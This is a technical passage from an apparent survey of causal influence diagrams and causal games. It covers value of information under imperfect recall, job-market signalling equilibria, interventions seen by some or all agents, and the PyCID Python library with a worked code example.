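*Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) begins with a small graph that the 2022 theorem does not cover. It resembles the third graph above, without the intermediate states. The agent sees a fair coin $Z$ only at $D_1$ and sees only $D_1$ when it chooses $D_2$. The utility is 1 if $D_2$ equals $Z$ and 0 otherwise. If the agent copies what it sees at both decisions, it gets 1. Without the link from $D_1$ to $D_2$, its expected utility is 0.5, so remembering the first decision is worth 0.5.

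In 2020, Lee and Bareinboim had published conditions under which an observation is certainly useless, and these also apply to insoluble graphs and to remembered decisions. Nobody knows whether they identify every observation that the graph shows to be useless. Carey and colleagues proved part of this. Their theorem concerns graphs with a single utility node that meet three requirements:

1. Every decision has a directed path to the utility.
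2. Every observation is d-connected to the utility, given the decision it informs and that decision's other observations.
3. For every observation $Z$ of every decision $D$, the policy node of $D$ is d-connected to the utility, given all the decisions and their observations except $Z$. If $Z$ is itself a decision, its own observations are left out too, unless another decision shares them. Any decision whose observations are all in the given set counts as part of the set.

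If a graph meets all three, then for every information link, including links from past decisions, there is a model in which the link has positive value.

The last sentence of the third requirement separates useful memories of decisions from useless ones. In the matching game with the added link, the agent observes nothing at $D_1$, so $D_1$ belongs to the given set and blocks the path from $\Pi_2$ to the utility. The theorem correctly does not apply, since the link is useless. In the coin example, $D_1$ depends on $Z$, which is outside the set, so the path $\Pi_2 \to D_2 \leftarrow D_1 \leftarrow Z \to U$ stays open.

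The main difficulty in insoluble graphs is that the agent can use an earlier decision to pass on information it was supposed to need later. Suppose a later decision has to match a hidden bit, which the agent can work out by combining a key $Z$ with an encrypted message. If the agent sees both at an earlier decision, it can decode the bit there and pass on the answer, so it doesn't need $Z$ at the later decision.

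Carey and colleagues prevent this by limiting the earlier decision to one bit and making the answer longer. The hidden variable now has two bits, the message shows the one in position $Z$, and at the later decision the agent has to name a position and the bit in it. The earlier decision can't pass on both the bit and its position, so the agent still needs $Z$. It always succeeds with $Z$, but without it the best probability of success is 0.75.

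This method does not work for every graph. In one of the paper's examples, the agent could learn $Z$ from another variable that copies it. Adding a little noise to the copy makes $Z$ useful again, and removing the link then lowers the best expected utility from 10.99 to at most 10.95. But if the graph has two more decisions, the agent can encode $Z$ by choosing whether their values agree, and read it from them later, so the link has no value in that model. The theorem shows that the first of Lee and Bareinboim's conditions is needed, but whether the others are needed is unproved, so a complete test for insoluble graphs is still an open problem.

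### The cost of forgetting

These results concern agents that forget what they saw or did. Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023), in *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, distinguish such forgetting from absent-mindedness, where an agent does not know whether it has already made a decision. Their example is a well-known puzzle about a driver who passes two identical motorway exits and cannot remember whether one has already gone by. The driver gets 0 for taking the first exit, 4 for taking the second and 1 for driving past both, and must use the same rule at each exit. Always leaving gives 0 and always driving on gives 1, but driving on with probability 2/3 gives 4/3 on average.

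A forgetful agent acting alone always has an optimal deterministic policy, but an absent-minded agent may need to randomise. The definitions of solubility and sufficient recall give each decision its own policy node, so they do not cover absent-mindedness. Fox and colleagues represent it with a single policy node with arrows to both decisions.

*What You Earn from What You Learn* (Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) studies how much an agent can lose by forgetting, a separate question from whether its problem is soluble. It considers decision trees without absent-mindedness and defines the value of recall as the best expected payoff with perfect recall divided by the best without it. It then takes the largest such ratio over all ways of assigning non-negative payoffs to the outcomes. Like the graphical tests, this maximum describes what the structure of a problem allows, whatever its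 payoffs.

For the matching game the ratio is 1, because nothing is random and the agent can plan the choices that lead to the best outcome. If the agent sees a fair coin, forgets it, and then has to match it, it gets 1 with recall and 0.5 without, so the ratio is 2. The ratio need not be a whole number. Suppose five situations are equally likely and each has one good outcome. The outcomes form a ring, and neighbouring outcomes require different choices at a point where the agent cannot tell their situations apart. The agent can get all five good outcomes with recall but at most two without it, so the ratio is 2.5. Berker and colleagues show that, for any graph, the value of recall can equal the fractional chromatic number, a measure of how many colours the graph needs if neighbours must differ and nodes may be coloured in fractions.

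They also prove that deciding whether the value of recall reaches a given threshold is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete. This class contains problems of deciding whether some choice of one thing works against every choice of another. Here, the question is whether some payoffs make every policy of the forgetful agent fall far enough short. The corresponding question for an agent that remembers everything but does not observe everything is NP-complete. It is easier because the best policy for such an agent can be computed quickly from the tree, so only the search for payoffs is hard. Unless the two classes are equal, the value of recall is strictly harder to compute, and a single run of the solvers that work well on many NP problems would not be enough.

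These results do not apply directly to influence diagrams, because a tree lists every outcome separately and can be exponentially larger than the diagram of the same problem. The tests for solubility and for useless links only require checking d-separation, which a computer can do quickly even in large diagrams.

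## Causal games: several agents in one diagram

With a single agent, decision rules can depend on each other in a circle only if the agent forgets something. With several agents, such circles are common even if everyone remembers everything, because each agent's best rule usually depends on the others' rules. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch extended influence diagrams to several agents in the early 2000s. In 2023, Hammond and colleagues also required the arrows to be causal, and called the result a causal game. The CID and the SCIM are causal games with one agent.

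### Multi-agent influence diagrams

A multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) has the same three types of node as an ordinary influence diagram, plus a set of agents. Each decision node and utility node belongs to one agent, and each agent tries to maximise the expected sum of its own utility nodes. The agents' policies together form a policy profile $\pi$, which completes the Bayesian network as a single agent's policy does in an ordinary influence diagram. A profile is a Nash equilibrium if no agent could raise its own expected utility by changing only its own policy.

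Hammond and colleagues use a version of the economist Michael Spence's 1973 job-market model. A worker is either hard-working or lazy and decides whether to go to university. A firm sees whether the worker has a degree, but not their temperament, and decides whether to hire them. A job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, and university subtracts 1 if the worker is hard-working or 2 if they are lazy. The table gives the worker's payoff first, then the firm's.

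| Worker | Hired | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-working, university | 4, 3 | −1, −1 |
| Hard-working, no university | 5, 3 | 0, −1 |
| Lazy, university | 3, −2 | −2, 0 |
| Lazy, no university | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

The firm's payoff does not depend on the degree, so the degree can matter to the firm only as evidence of the worker's temperament. In the diagram, $T$ is temperament, $D^1$ and $U^1$ are the worker's decision and utility, and $D^2$ and $U^2$ are the firm's. The information links are $T \to D^1$ and $D^1 \to D^2$. Arrows run to the worker's utility from $T$, $D^1$ and $D^2$, and to the firm's utility from $T$ and $D^2$.

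Koller and Milch wanted to represent games compactly and compute their equilibria, and neither task requires causal arrows. The arrows between chance nodes in a MAID may therefore represent only association, as in an ordinary influence diagram. A MAID can have the right equilibria and still lead to wrong predictions about the effects of intervening on those nodes.

### The definitions of 2023

A causal game is a MAID that becomes a causal Bayesian network under every policy profile. This means the truncated factorisation, with the agents' decision rules as the factors for the decision nodes, must give the correct distribution for every profile and every hard intervention. The condition covers every profile because the modeller has to draw the arrows before knowing what the agents will do.

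A structural causal game also has an exogenous noise variable for each node, and these variables are independent. The game must become a structural causal model whenever every agent uses a deterministic rule. Such a rule may take the decision's own noise variable as an input. These definitions complete a table that already contained most of the field's models.

| | No agents | One agent | Several agents |
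|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Bayesian network | Influence diagram | MAID |
| Intervention | Causal Bayesian network | CID | Causal game |
| Counterfactuals | Structural causal model | SCIM | Structural causal game |

With one agent, the policy profile is just that agent's policy. A one-agent causal game is a CID with a parameterisation, like the CID model of 2019, because a causal game includes its probabilities, whereas the CID of 2021 is only a graph. A one-agent structural causal game is a SCIM, although the two papers represent an agent's random choices differently.

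Fixing what every other agent does also reduces a larger game to a single-agent problem, because the other agents' decisions become chance nodes. Hammond and colleagues do this with an assistance game, in which a human and a robot share rewards but only the human knows what the rewards depend on. They consider the point at which only the robot's last decision remains. A path runs from the human's preferences through the human's action to the robot's decision, so the graph allows a response incentive on those preferences, which is what the designers of such a system want. The graph also allows an instrumental control incentive on the next state of the world. The 2021 theorems apply here because only one decision is left. Extending them to several agents who are all still choosing was left to future work, which might ask whether an agent has an incentive in some equilibria or in all of them.

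### Mechanised games

The arrows of a causal game show what the firm sees when it decides, but not why it uses one hiring rule rather than another, which depends on its payoffs and on who goes to university. To represent this, Hammond and colleagues give every variable an extra parent, called a mechanism variable, whose value is the whole table or decision rule for the variable it points to. They write it $\Theta_V$ for a chance or utility node $V$ and $\Pi_D$ for a decision $D$. The policy nodes in the definition of solubility are the mechanism variables for decisions.

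Each $\Pi_D$ then gets arrows from the other mechanism variables that the agent takes into account. A rationality relation $r_D$ specifies which decision rules the agent might choose for each combination of their values. If agent $i$ always plays a best response, the relation is

$$\pi_D \in r_D \iff \pi_D \in \arg\max_{\hat\pi_D} \; \sum_{U \in \mathbf{U}^i} \mathbb{E}_{(\hat\pi_D,\, \pi_{-D})}[U],$$

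where $\pi_{-D}$ stands for all the other decision rules. This is a relation and not a function because several rules can be equally good, and nothing in the model says which of them the agent will pick. It must allow at least one rule in every case. Other relations can describe less capable agents, such as one that settles for any rule within some distance of the best.

The graph with these additions is a mechanised game, and a policy profile that satisfies every rationality relation is a rational outcome. If each agent has one decision and plays a best response, the rational outcomes are exactly the Nash equilibria. The model assumes that all agents know the game's parameters.

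In the job market, the firm's best rule depends on the worker's rule, which determines what a degree reveals about temperament. The worker's best rule depends on the firm's, which determines how much a degree improves the chance of a job. The mechanised graph therefore has a cycle, $\Pi_{D^1} \to \Pi_{D^2} \to \Pi_{D^1}$. The original variables still form an acyclic graph, since the worker's education comes before the firm's decision. The cycle expresses a condition that the two rules must satisfy together, which can have one solution, many or none.

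D-separation again shows which arrows between mechanisms are needed. For example, there is no arrow from $\Theta_{U^2}$ to $\Pi_{D^1}$, because a worker who knows the firm's hiring rule doesn't also need to know the firm's payoffs. There is an arrow from $\Theta_T$ to $\Pi_{D^1}$, because the worker's set of optimal rules depends on how common each temperament is. If everybody were hard-working, any plan for what to do when lazy would be optimal.

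Fox and colleagues give an example with no solution, based on a game in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Bob has to submit his choice in advance and confirm it on the day, when he has forgotten what he submitted. If his two choices disagree, he loses. If Alice's choice is predictable, Bob can always beat her, so she would do better to change it. She will randomise only if Bob is as likely to choose heads twice as tails twice. But if Bob randomises separately for each choice, his choices will then disagree at least half the time, and he would do better to pick one side and stick to it.

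Bob could avoid the problem by tossing one coin at the start and using the result both times. Fox and colleagues represent this with an extra decision node that has arrows to both of his choices. Without such a node, an equilibrium is guaranteed if every agent has sufficient recall, but Bob does not have it.

Causal models usually assume that mechanisms are independent, so that changing one leaves the others unchanged. This is reasonable for a thermometer or a gene, but not for a firm that revises its hiring rule when it learns that students have changed their behaviour.

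### Equilibria of the job market

Suppose half of all workers are hard-working. Let $b$ be the probability that an applicant is hard-working, given their education. Hiring the applicant is worth $3b - 2(1-b) = 5b - 2$ to the firm, and rejecting them is worth $-b$. The firm therefore hires if $b$ is above one third, rejects if it is below, and is indifferent if it equals one third. The game has three families of equilibria.

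| Equilibrium | Worker | Firm's chance of hiring a graduate | Firm's chance of hiring a non-graduate | Worker's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No university | Never goes | Any $q$ from 0 to 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Mixed | Goes half the time if hard-working, never if lazy | 1 | 0.8 | 4 |
| University | Always goes | 1 | Any $q$ from 0 to 0.6 | 3.5 |

In the no-university equilibria, a degree would only make a worker worse off, because the firm hires every worker who doesn't have one. The firm never meets a graduate, so any rule for graduates is a best response.

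In the mixed equilibrium, a quarter of all workers are hard-working people without degrees and half are lazy people without degrees. A non-graduate is therefore hard-working with probability one third, and the firm is willing to hire 80% of non-graduates. A hard-working person gets $5 - 1 = 4$ with a degree and $0.8 \times 5 = 4$ without one, so they are willing to randomise. A lazy person would get only 3 with a degree, so they don't get one.

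In the university equilibria, workers go to university because the firm hires too few non-graduates. Lazy workers get a utility of 3 by going, so their chance of a job without a degree must be at most 0.6.

Hiring everyone is a best response for the firm in all of these equilibria, and its expected payoff is always 0.5. Without the information link $D^1 \to D^2$, the firm hires every applicant, nobody goes to university, and the worker gets 5. In the university equilibria, the link therefore lowers the worker's payoff by 1.5 without benefiting the firm. With a single agent, an extra information link can never lower the best attainable utility. But Hammond and colleagues point out that in a game, information can harm the agent that receives it if the other agents know it has that information.

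### Announced and unannounced interventions

Since there is usually no reason to expect one equilibrium over another, the answer to a question about a causal game is a set, with one value for each rational outcome consistent with what is known. Suppose someone sees the worker at university and asks for the worker's expected utility. Seeing the worker there rules out the no-university equilibria. In the mixed equilibrium, anyone at university is hard-working and gets 4, while in the university equilibria the average worker gets 3.5. The answer is therefore $\{3.5, 4\}$. One can make statements that hold in every equilibrium, report the highest and lowest values, or assign probabilities to the equilibria and take an average.

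The effect of an intervention also depends on whether the agents know about it when they choose their policies. Agents can adapt to a pre-policy intervention because it comes before that choice, whereas a post-policy intervention comes afterwards and leaves their decision rules unchanged. In a mechanised game, a pre-policy intervention changes a mechanism variable, and its effects travel along the arrows between mechanisms. A post-policy intervention changes one of the original variables, which have no arrows back to the mechanisms.

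Suppose somebody forces the worker to go to university and the firm does not know. Forced attendance costs 1.5 on average, because it applies to lazy and hard-working people alike. In the mixed and university equilibria the firm hires all graduates, so the worker gets $5 - 1.5 = 3.5$. In the no-university equilibria it hires graduates with probability $q$, so the worker gets

$$5q - 1.5,$$

where $q$ can be anything from 0 to 1. The answer is therefore the whole interval from −1.5 to 3.5. Hammond and colleagues give only its two ends, −1.5 and 3.5, although their own description of the equilibria allows every value of $q$.

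Now suppose a lottery sends half of all workers to university, regardless of temperament, and the firm knows this. The firm can't infer temperament from a degree, so it hires everyone. The worker's average payoff is 5 minus an average cost of 0.75, or 4.25. Workers don't randomise this way in any equilibrium of the original game, so this rule could not have been observed there, but imposing it still has a definite result.

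The same method gives the results of announcing the compulsion and of keeping the lottery secret.

| Intervention | Firm does not know | Firm knows |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone must go to university | −1.5 to 3.5 | 3.5 |
| A lottery sends half of workers | 1.75 to 4.25 | 4.25 |

In both cases, announcing the intervention gives the worker the best result that was possible under secrecy. The low values come from a firm that would reject graduates if it met any. Trembling-hand perfection, a stricter definition of equilibrium that requires rules to remain sensible if agents occasionally make mistakes, does not exclude this seemingly unreasonable rule, because the firm's reply depends on who makes the mistakes. If lazy workers go to university by mistake more often than hard-working ones, rejecting graduates can be sensible, and if the proportions are exactly right, any value of $q$ is sensible.

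The interval would shrink if the firm's payoff depended on the worker's education and not on their temperament. The firm's best reply to each applicant would then no longer depend on the worker's rule, so its decision would form a subgame, a part of the game that can be solved separately. A firm that preferred graduates would have to plan to hire them. The usual way to draw such games is a tree with a branch for every sequence of events. In the tree for this problem, the firm's decision does not form a subgame, because the firm cannot tell the branches for hard-working and lazy workers apart. Hammond and colleagues prove that every subgame of a tree has a counterpart in the corresponding diagram, but the diagram may contain additional subgames.

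Hammond and colleagues' largest example is a proposal by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority to stop home insurers from charging new and existing customers different prices. They show how to write the ban as a pre-policy intervention, since insurers would know about it when setting prices. It removes the information link from a customer's current insurer to each firm's price. In a model with two firms, they conclude that existing customers would pay £288 at one firm and £250 at the other, instead of £244 at both. But these prices are not an equilibrium of the model, so the predicted price rise does not follow from it. Switching costs a customer £38, so customers at the more expensive firm are indifferent between staying and leaving. If they stay, the cheaper firm could charge £295 without losing anyone, because customers value a policy at £296. If they leave, the more expensive firm could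 keep them by charging £287.

The single-agent incentive concepts already used both kinds of intervention. The definition of value of control lets the agent adapt to a change, whereas the definition of an instrumental control incentive holds the agent's policy fixed.

In 2002, Dawid treated a soft intervention on a variable as a hard intervention on its mechanism variable. Hammond and colleagues consider the two essentially equivalent for a single agent with sufficient recall, but not for several agents, who may adapt to each other's changes. The equivalence also requires that the single agent not adapt. The fitness tracker system, for example, has sufficient recall because it makes only one decision. Suppose faulty firmware makes the tracker's count match activity with probability 0.2 instead of 0.8. If this soft intervention comes after the system has chosen its policy, the system keeps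 following the count and its expected utility falls from 0.8 to 0.2. If the change is a hard intervention on the mechanism, the system can respond by doing the opposite of what the count suggests, which keeps its expected utility at 0.8.

### Counterfactuals and random choices

A structural causal game requires deterministic functions, but an equilibrium may need random choices, as when the firm hires non-graduates with probability 0.8. The modeller has to express that random choice as a deterministic function of a noise variable. Infinitely many functions would work, and Dawid's objection applies because the choice of function can change counterfactuals.

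Hammond and colleagues propose a standard construction. The noise variable for a decision $D$ is a collection of independent random draws, one for each decision rule $\pi_D$ that the agent could use and each situation $\mathrm{pa}_D$ that it could face. Each draw has the distribution that the rule prescribes:

$$P\big(\mathcal{E}_D^{\,\pi_D,\,\mathrm{pa}_D} = d\big) = \pi_D(d \mid \mathrm{pa}_D)$$

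The function for $D$ looks up and returns the draw for the current rule and situation. The agent controls the rule but not the draws. This construction reproduces every randomised rule exactly, which the finite noise variable in a SCIM cannot do.

Because the draws are independent, you cannot infer from what an agent did in one situation what it would have done in another. Suppose a firm hires half of its graduate applicants and half of the others. Under the standard construction, a rejected non-graduate would have had a 50% chance of being hired if they had a degree. But if the firm actually decides by tossing one coin per applicant before looking at their education, that person would have been rejected even with a degree.

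The draws for different rules are independent too, which can give odd results. If the firm hired a non-graduate under a rule of hiring 80% of them, the standard construction gives a probability of 0.81 that it would have hired the same person under a rule of 81%, since the new rule has a fresh draw. If the firm instead gives applicants random scores and hires those below a threshold, it would certainly have hired that person under the 81% rule. Hammond and colleagues intend their construction for cases where the modeller knows nothing about how an agent randomises, so a modeller who knew about the scores should use them instead.

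With the functions in place, we can compute counterfactuals by applying the usual three steps to each equilibrium. Suppose the worker did not go to university, and we want to know what their utility would have been if they had, with the firm's rule unchanged. The observation excludes the university equilibria. In the mixed equilibrium, a third of non-graduates are hard-working, so a degree would have subtracted $5/3$ from the worker's utility on average, leaving $10/3$. In the no-university equilibria, the result is again $5q - 1.5$. The full answer is therefore the interval from −1.5 to 3.5, although Hammond and colleagues give only 3.5.

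Pre-policy counterfactuals raise another problem. If the worker had followed a different rule and the firm had known, the firm might have changed its own rule, so it is unclear how much we can infer from the equilibrium that was played about the one that would have been played. The simplest approach is to recompute every decision rule from scratch, but this can discard useful evidence, for example about an agent whose choice of rule could not have been affected by the change. An alternative is to recompute only the rules that the intervention affects and keep the rest. Hammond and colleagues provide an algorithm for this but mostly use the simpler approach.

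### Interventions that only some agents see

The 2023 definitions allow an intervention to be known to every agent or to none. But a worker may have another job offer that the firm does not know about, while the firm has a new hiring quota that the worker does not know about. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends the theory to such cases by specifying which interventions each agent can see.

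They build every intervention from four basic operations: changing how one of the original variables depends on its parents, changing a mechanism variable, adding a variable and removing one. They prove that these operations can turn any causal game into any other. The general proof is not very informative, since it simply adds all the variables of the new game, removes the old ones and introduces new rationality relations. In practice, far fewer operations are often enough.

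Mishra and colleagues handle agents' different views of the game by arranging the operations in stages, so that each agent's view matches the game at some stage. This is always possible because a later stage can undo an earlier one. At each stage, the method finds a rational outcome of the current game, fixes the policies of the agents who will see no further changes, and moves on. An agent that sees none of the interventions treats them as post-policy, and one that sees them all treats them as pre-policy. If a stage has several rational outcomes, the algorithm picks one at random, so a single run gives only one of the possible answers.

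One use is to analyse commitment. Suppose a leader chooses between Top and Bottom and a follower chooses between Left and Right, without seeing the leader's choice. The table gives the leader's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Top is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so the only equilibrium is Top and Left, and the leader gets 2. If the leader commits to Bottom and the follower knows, the follower switches to Right and the leader gets 3. In the mechanised game, this commitment is a hard intervention on the leader's decision rule that the follower can see. The leader can do even better by committing to Top with probability two thirds. The follower is then indifferent between Left and Right, and if they choose Right, the leader's expected payoff is about 3.67.

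A commitment that the follower cannot see has no such benefit. The follower still chooses Left, and a leader who is bound to Bottom gets 1, less than without any commitment. (Mishra and colleagues give 2, which does not match their payoffs.)

Partial visibility can also make a reward backfire. Alice and Bob face a prisoner's dilemma in which each serves one year if both cooperate and two years if both defect. If only one cooperates, that person serves five years and the other goes free. Both therefore defect, serving four years in total. Now suppose Alice is told that both will go free if both cooperate, but the offer is withdrawn without her knowledge before Bob chooses. In the game Alice sees, mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium. If she therefore cooperates half the time while Bob defects, they serve an average of 4.5 years in total.

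Alice's mistake depends on how the method treats her beliefs. The method calculates her choice in a game where Bob faces the same offer, and it cannot separately represent what she thinks Bob knows. If Alice suspected that Bob had not heard about the offer, she would defect.

Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025) adopt the definition of a causal game in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, a guide for practitioners. In their example, a state is strong or weak with equal probability and sends an adversary either an explicit or a vague warning. The adversary sees both the warning and the state's strength, then decides whether to attack. The state gets 1 if it is not attacked, 0 if attacked while strong and −1 if attacked while weak. In one equilibrium, only a strong state sends an explicit warning, and the adversary attacks only a weak state. Observing an explicit warning therefore implies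 that the state is strong, so its expected utility is 1. If its allies force it to send an explicit warning, its expected utility is 0, because it is still equally likely to be weak, and a weak state gets attacked.

Vonk and colleagues leave out pre-policy interventions, arguing that these add nothing to the practical requirements for building a model. The omission is harmless in their example because an adversary that can see the state's strength gains nothing from the warning. In the job market, however, whether the firm knows that university is compulsory can change the worker's utility by 5.

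Causal Bayesian games relax the assumption that everyone knows the game. The agents are unsure which of several causal graphs is correct, and each has private beliefs about it. However, the definition does not allow a directed path from one agent's decision to another's, so it excludes the job market example, where the firm sees whether the worker has a degree.

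## PyCID: the definitions in software

PyCID is an open-source Python library for building and solving causal influence diagrams and causal games. James Fox, Tom Everitt, Ryan Carey and colleagues presented it at the Python in Science conference in 2021. According to the Causal Incentives project's documentation page, *PyCID*, the library is built on pgmpy, which handles Bayesian networks, and NetworkX, which handles graphs.

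### The classes

PyCID users work mainly with three classes: `CausalBayesianNetwork` for models without agents, `CID` for one agent and `MACID` for several. Safety CLI's *Pycid*, a list of the package's versions, shows that `CausalBayesianNetwork` was added in version 0.2.5. Its methods were previously in `MACIDBase`, which now inherits them from `CausalBayesianNetwork` and adds some of its own.

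| Class | Inherits from | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| `CausalBayesianNetwork` | pgmpy's Bayesian network class | Interventions |
| `MACIDBase` | `CausalBayesianNetwork` | Agents, decision nodes, utility nodes and policies |
| `CID` | `MACIDBase` | Optimal policies for one agent |
| `MACID` | `MACIDBase` | Equilibria and subgames |

PyCID's class structure differs slightly from the theory. Fox (2024), in the Oxford doctoral thesis *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*, treats a CID as a special case of a causal game. In the code, `CID` and `MACID` both inherit from a shared base class, rather than one from the other, and `CID` gives that base class a single agent.

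The term `CID` is also broader in PyCID than in the 2021 paper, where a CID is only a graph. A `CID` object starts as a graph. If the user adds probabilities, it becomes a CID model in the 2019 sense.

No class records whether the arrows are causal. Hammond and colleagues point out that MAIDs and causal games have the same syntax, so one class can represent both, and that a user whose arrows are not causal should avoid the intervention methods. The software can't enforce this. Given the fitness tracker diagram with the arrow from step count to activity, it would calculate that shaking the tracker makes the wearer active with probability 0.8.

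### Decisions without a distribution

*Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) gives the theory behind the multi-agent code. As in that paper, a decision node in PyCID has no distribution until its agent has a policy. The user specifies a distribution or function for a chance or utility node, but only a list of options for a decision node.

Before the decision has a policy, PyCID can still compute any probability that does not depend on that policy. For example, if $S$ affects $D$ and both affect $U$, PyCID will compute the probability of $S$ but return an error when asked for the expected value of $U$. It checks for dependence by giving every node an extra parent and testing whether the decision's extra parent is d-connected to the queried variable. These extra parents are mechanism variables, but they are only graph nodes and have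 no values.

### A short program

The package's introductory example has one decision. $S$ is −1 or 1 with equal probability, the agent sees $S$ and chooses $D$ from the same two values, and the utility is the product of $S$ and $D$. The program below builds this model, solves it, and runs five queries on it.

```python
import pycid

edges = [("S", "D"), ("S", "U"), ("D", "U")]
cid = pycid.CID(edges, decisions=["D"], utilities=["U"])

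cid.add_cpds(
    U=lambda S, D: S * D,
    D=[-1, 1],
    S=pycid.discrete_uniform([-1, 1]),
)

cid.impute_optimal_policy()

print(cid.expected_utility({}))
print(cid.expected_utility({"D": 1}))
print(cid.expected_utility({}, intervention={"D": 1}))
print(pycid.admits_voi(cid, "D", "S"))
print(pycid.quantitative_voi(cid, "D", "S"))
```

The list `edges` and the call to `pycid.CID` define the graph. All three arrows have the same form in the list, but the arrow from $S$ to $D$ is an information link only because the next line names $D$ as a decision. $S$ is not listed as a decision or a utility, so it is a chance node.

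`add_cpds` supplies the parameterisation (a "CPD" is a conditional probability distribution). It gives $S$ a distribution, $D$ its options, and $U$ a function whose arguments have the same names as its parents. PyCID converts the function into a probability table in which each row puts all the probability on one value.

`impute_optimal_policy` then finds a decision rule that maximises expected utility and attaches it to $D$. Here the rule is to copy $S$. The diagram is now a causal Bayesian network, which the remaining lines query.

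| Question | Output |
|---|---|
| Expected utility under the optimal policy | 1.0 |
| Expected utility given that $D$ is observed to be 1 | 1.0 |
| Expected utility if someone sets $D$ to 1 | 0.0 |
| Does the graph allow value of information for $S$? | True |
| How much is seeing $S$ worth? | 1.0 |

The second and third outputs differ for the same reason as in the step-counter example. Under the optimal policy, the agent chooses 1 only when $S$ is 1, so observing that choice implies a utility of 1. Setting $D$ to 1 cuts the information link, so $S$ is still equally likely to be −1 or 1 and the average utility is zero.

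The last two lines concern value of information. `admits_voi` uses only the graph, and returns True because the arrow from $S$ to $U$ leaves them d-connected given $D$. `quantitative_voi` solves the model with and without the information link and returns the difference in expected utility. An agent that can't see $S$ gets an expected utility of 0 whatever it does, so the difference is 1.

### Changing the model before or after solving it

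The order of the calls determines whether the agent adapts to an intervention. Suppose the following line comes after the program has solved the model:

```python
cid.add_cpds(U=lambda S, D: -S * D)
```

This is a soft intervention that reverses the sign of the utility. The agent's policy is still to copy $S$, so the expected utility is now −1. Calling `impute_optimal_policy` again lets the agent adapt by choosing the opposite of $S$, which raises the expected utility to 1.

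The first result is the effect of a post-policy intervention, and the second is the effect of a pre-policy one. PyCID can compute both without a separate command for each, but users have to keep track of which one they are computing. They can easily forget the second call and report −1 for an agent that was supposed to know about the change.

### Recall, equilibria and subgames

PyCID follows the limited-memory convention, in which an agent remembers an earlier observation only if the user draws an arrow for it. The method `sufficient_recall` builds the relevance graph for an agent's decisions and checks it for cycles. The method returns False for the game in which one agent makes two matching choices without seeing the first, and True once the diagram has an arrow from the first choice to the second.

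For models with several agents, `get_ne` returns Nash equilibria and `get_spe` returns subgame perfect equilibria, in which the policies also form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. Both methods use solvers from Gambit, an older package for game theory. According to Gambit's *Equilibrium computation*, `enumpure` lists equilibria in which no player chooses at random, and `enummixed` lists the equilibria of two-player games.

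In the job market, `enumpure` should find three equilibria. In two, no worker goes to university, and these differ only in whether the firm would hire a graduate. In the third, every worker goes and the firm hires only graduates. `enumpure` does not search for the equilibrium in which hard-working people randomise.

A solver that returns a finite list cannot give the complete answer here, because the chance $q$ of hiring a graduate can take any value from 0 to 1 in the no-university equilibria. Computing the worker's expected utility under secretly forced attendance for each of the three equilibria gives −1.5, 3.5 and 3.5, which are only the endpoints of the full interval.

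PyCID finds subgame perfect equilibria by working backwards through the diagram's subgames, solving each in turn. Koller and Milch's original algorithm found one such equilibrium, whereas PyCID's version finds all those in which no agent randomizes its decisions.

Hammond and colleagues tested how much time this saves. In their test game, every agent places a coin heads or tails up. The first agent scores 1 if all the coins show heads and 0 otherwise. The other agents play in pairs, where one member wins if their coins match and the other wins if they differ. Each pair's payoffs depend only on its own coins, so each pair forms a subgame in the diagram. PyCID can solve the pairs separately, find that their members choose heads or tails with equal probability, and then work out that the first agent should choose heads. The equivalent game tree has no smaller subgames, so a solver must handle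 all the agents together. With nine agents, finding an equilibrium from the diagram was about a thousand times faster than from the tree.

Hammond and colleagues chose this game to show the advantage, and it is close to the best case. A game like the job market, where the two agents' rules depend on each other, has no smaller subgame in either form, and they expect the times to be similar for such games.

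### Incentive tests

PyCID has graphical tests for all four incentive concepts in the 2021 paper. Its documentation describes them as tests for diagrams with a single decision, the case the 2021 theorems cover. For value of information and value of control, PyCID can also compute the amount in a particular model. The results for $S$ in the example program are as follows.

| Concept | Does the graph allow it for $S$? | Amount in this model |
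|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Yes | 1 |
| Value of control | Yes | 0 |
| Response incentive | Yes | No function |
| Instrumental control incentive | No | No function |

The value of control is zero because the agent already gets the highest possible utility without choosing $S$. The graph still allows a positive value of control, since another model with the same arrows might reward control over $S$. There is no instrumental control incentive because no path leads from the decision to $S$.

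PyCID lacks a numerical function only for the two concepts whose definitions use counterfactuals. In general, whether a model has these incentives depends on its structural functions, which PyCID does not store.

For models with several agents, the library instead has tests for reasoning patterns, a concept from Avi Pfeffer and Ya'akov Gal. They identified four reasons why an agent in a game might care about its decision, each with its own graphical test. One is signalling, as when a worker gets a degree because the firm will treat it as evidence of temperament.

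### What the library leaves out

Hammond and colleagues describe PyCID as covering the first two levels of Pearl's hierarchy, association and intervention. It therefore has no class for a SCIM or a structural causal game. PyCID uses the function for $U$ in the example program to fill in a table, although it looks like a structural function, and no node has its own noise variable. A randomised policy is also a table of probabilities, as in the 2019 definition, rather than a function of the decision's noise, as in the 2021 definition.

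A user can get round this by adding the noise as ordinary chance nodes. In the step counter example, the noise variable $N$ becomes a chance node with an arrow to the count $S$. The user can then carry out Pearl's three steps by hand. To find what the counter would have shown if the person had stayed on the sofa, the user computes the distribution of $N$ given an active day and a low count, enters the result as the new distribution of $N$, sets $A$ to 0, and reads off the distribution of $S$.

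If there are several noise nodes, observing a common effect can make them dependent, just as the guest's sneeze makes a cold and an allergy dependent. When that happens, separate distributions for each node would lose the dependence, so the user has to combine the nodes into one that holds their joint distribution.

PyCID also mostly lacks mechanised games. The extra parents it uses for its graphical tests have no arrows between them and no rationality relations, so a user cannot specify an agent that settles for a nearly optimal decision rule. The library has no built-in way to show an intervention to some agents and hide it from others, as Mishra and colleagues do. A user could probably reproduce their method by solving the game in stages and fixing policies along the way.

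### Releases and maintenance

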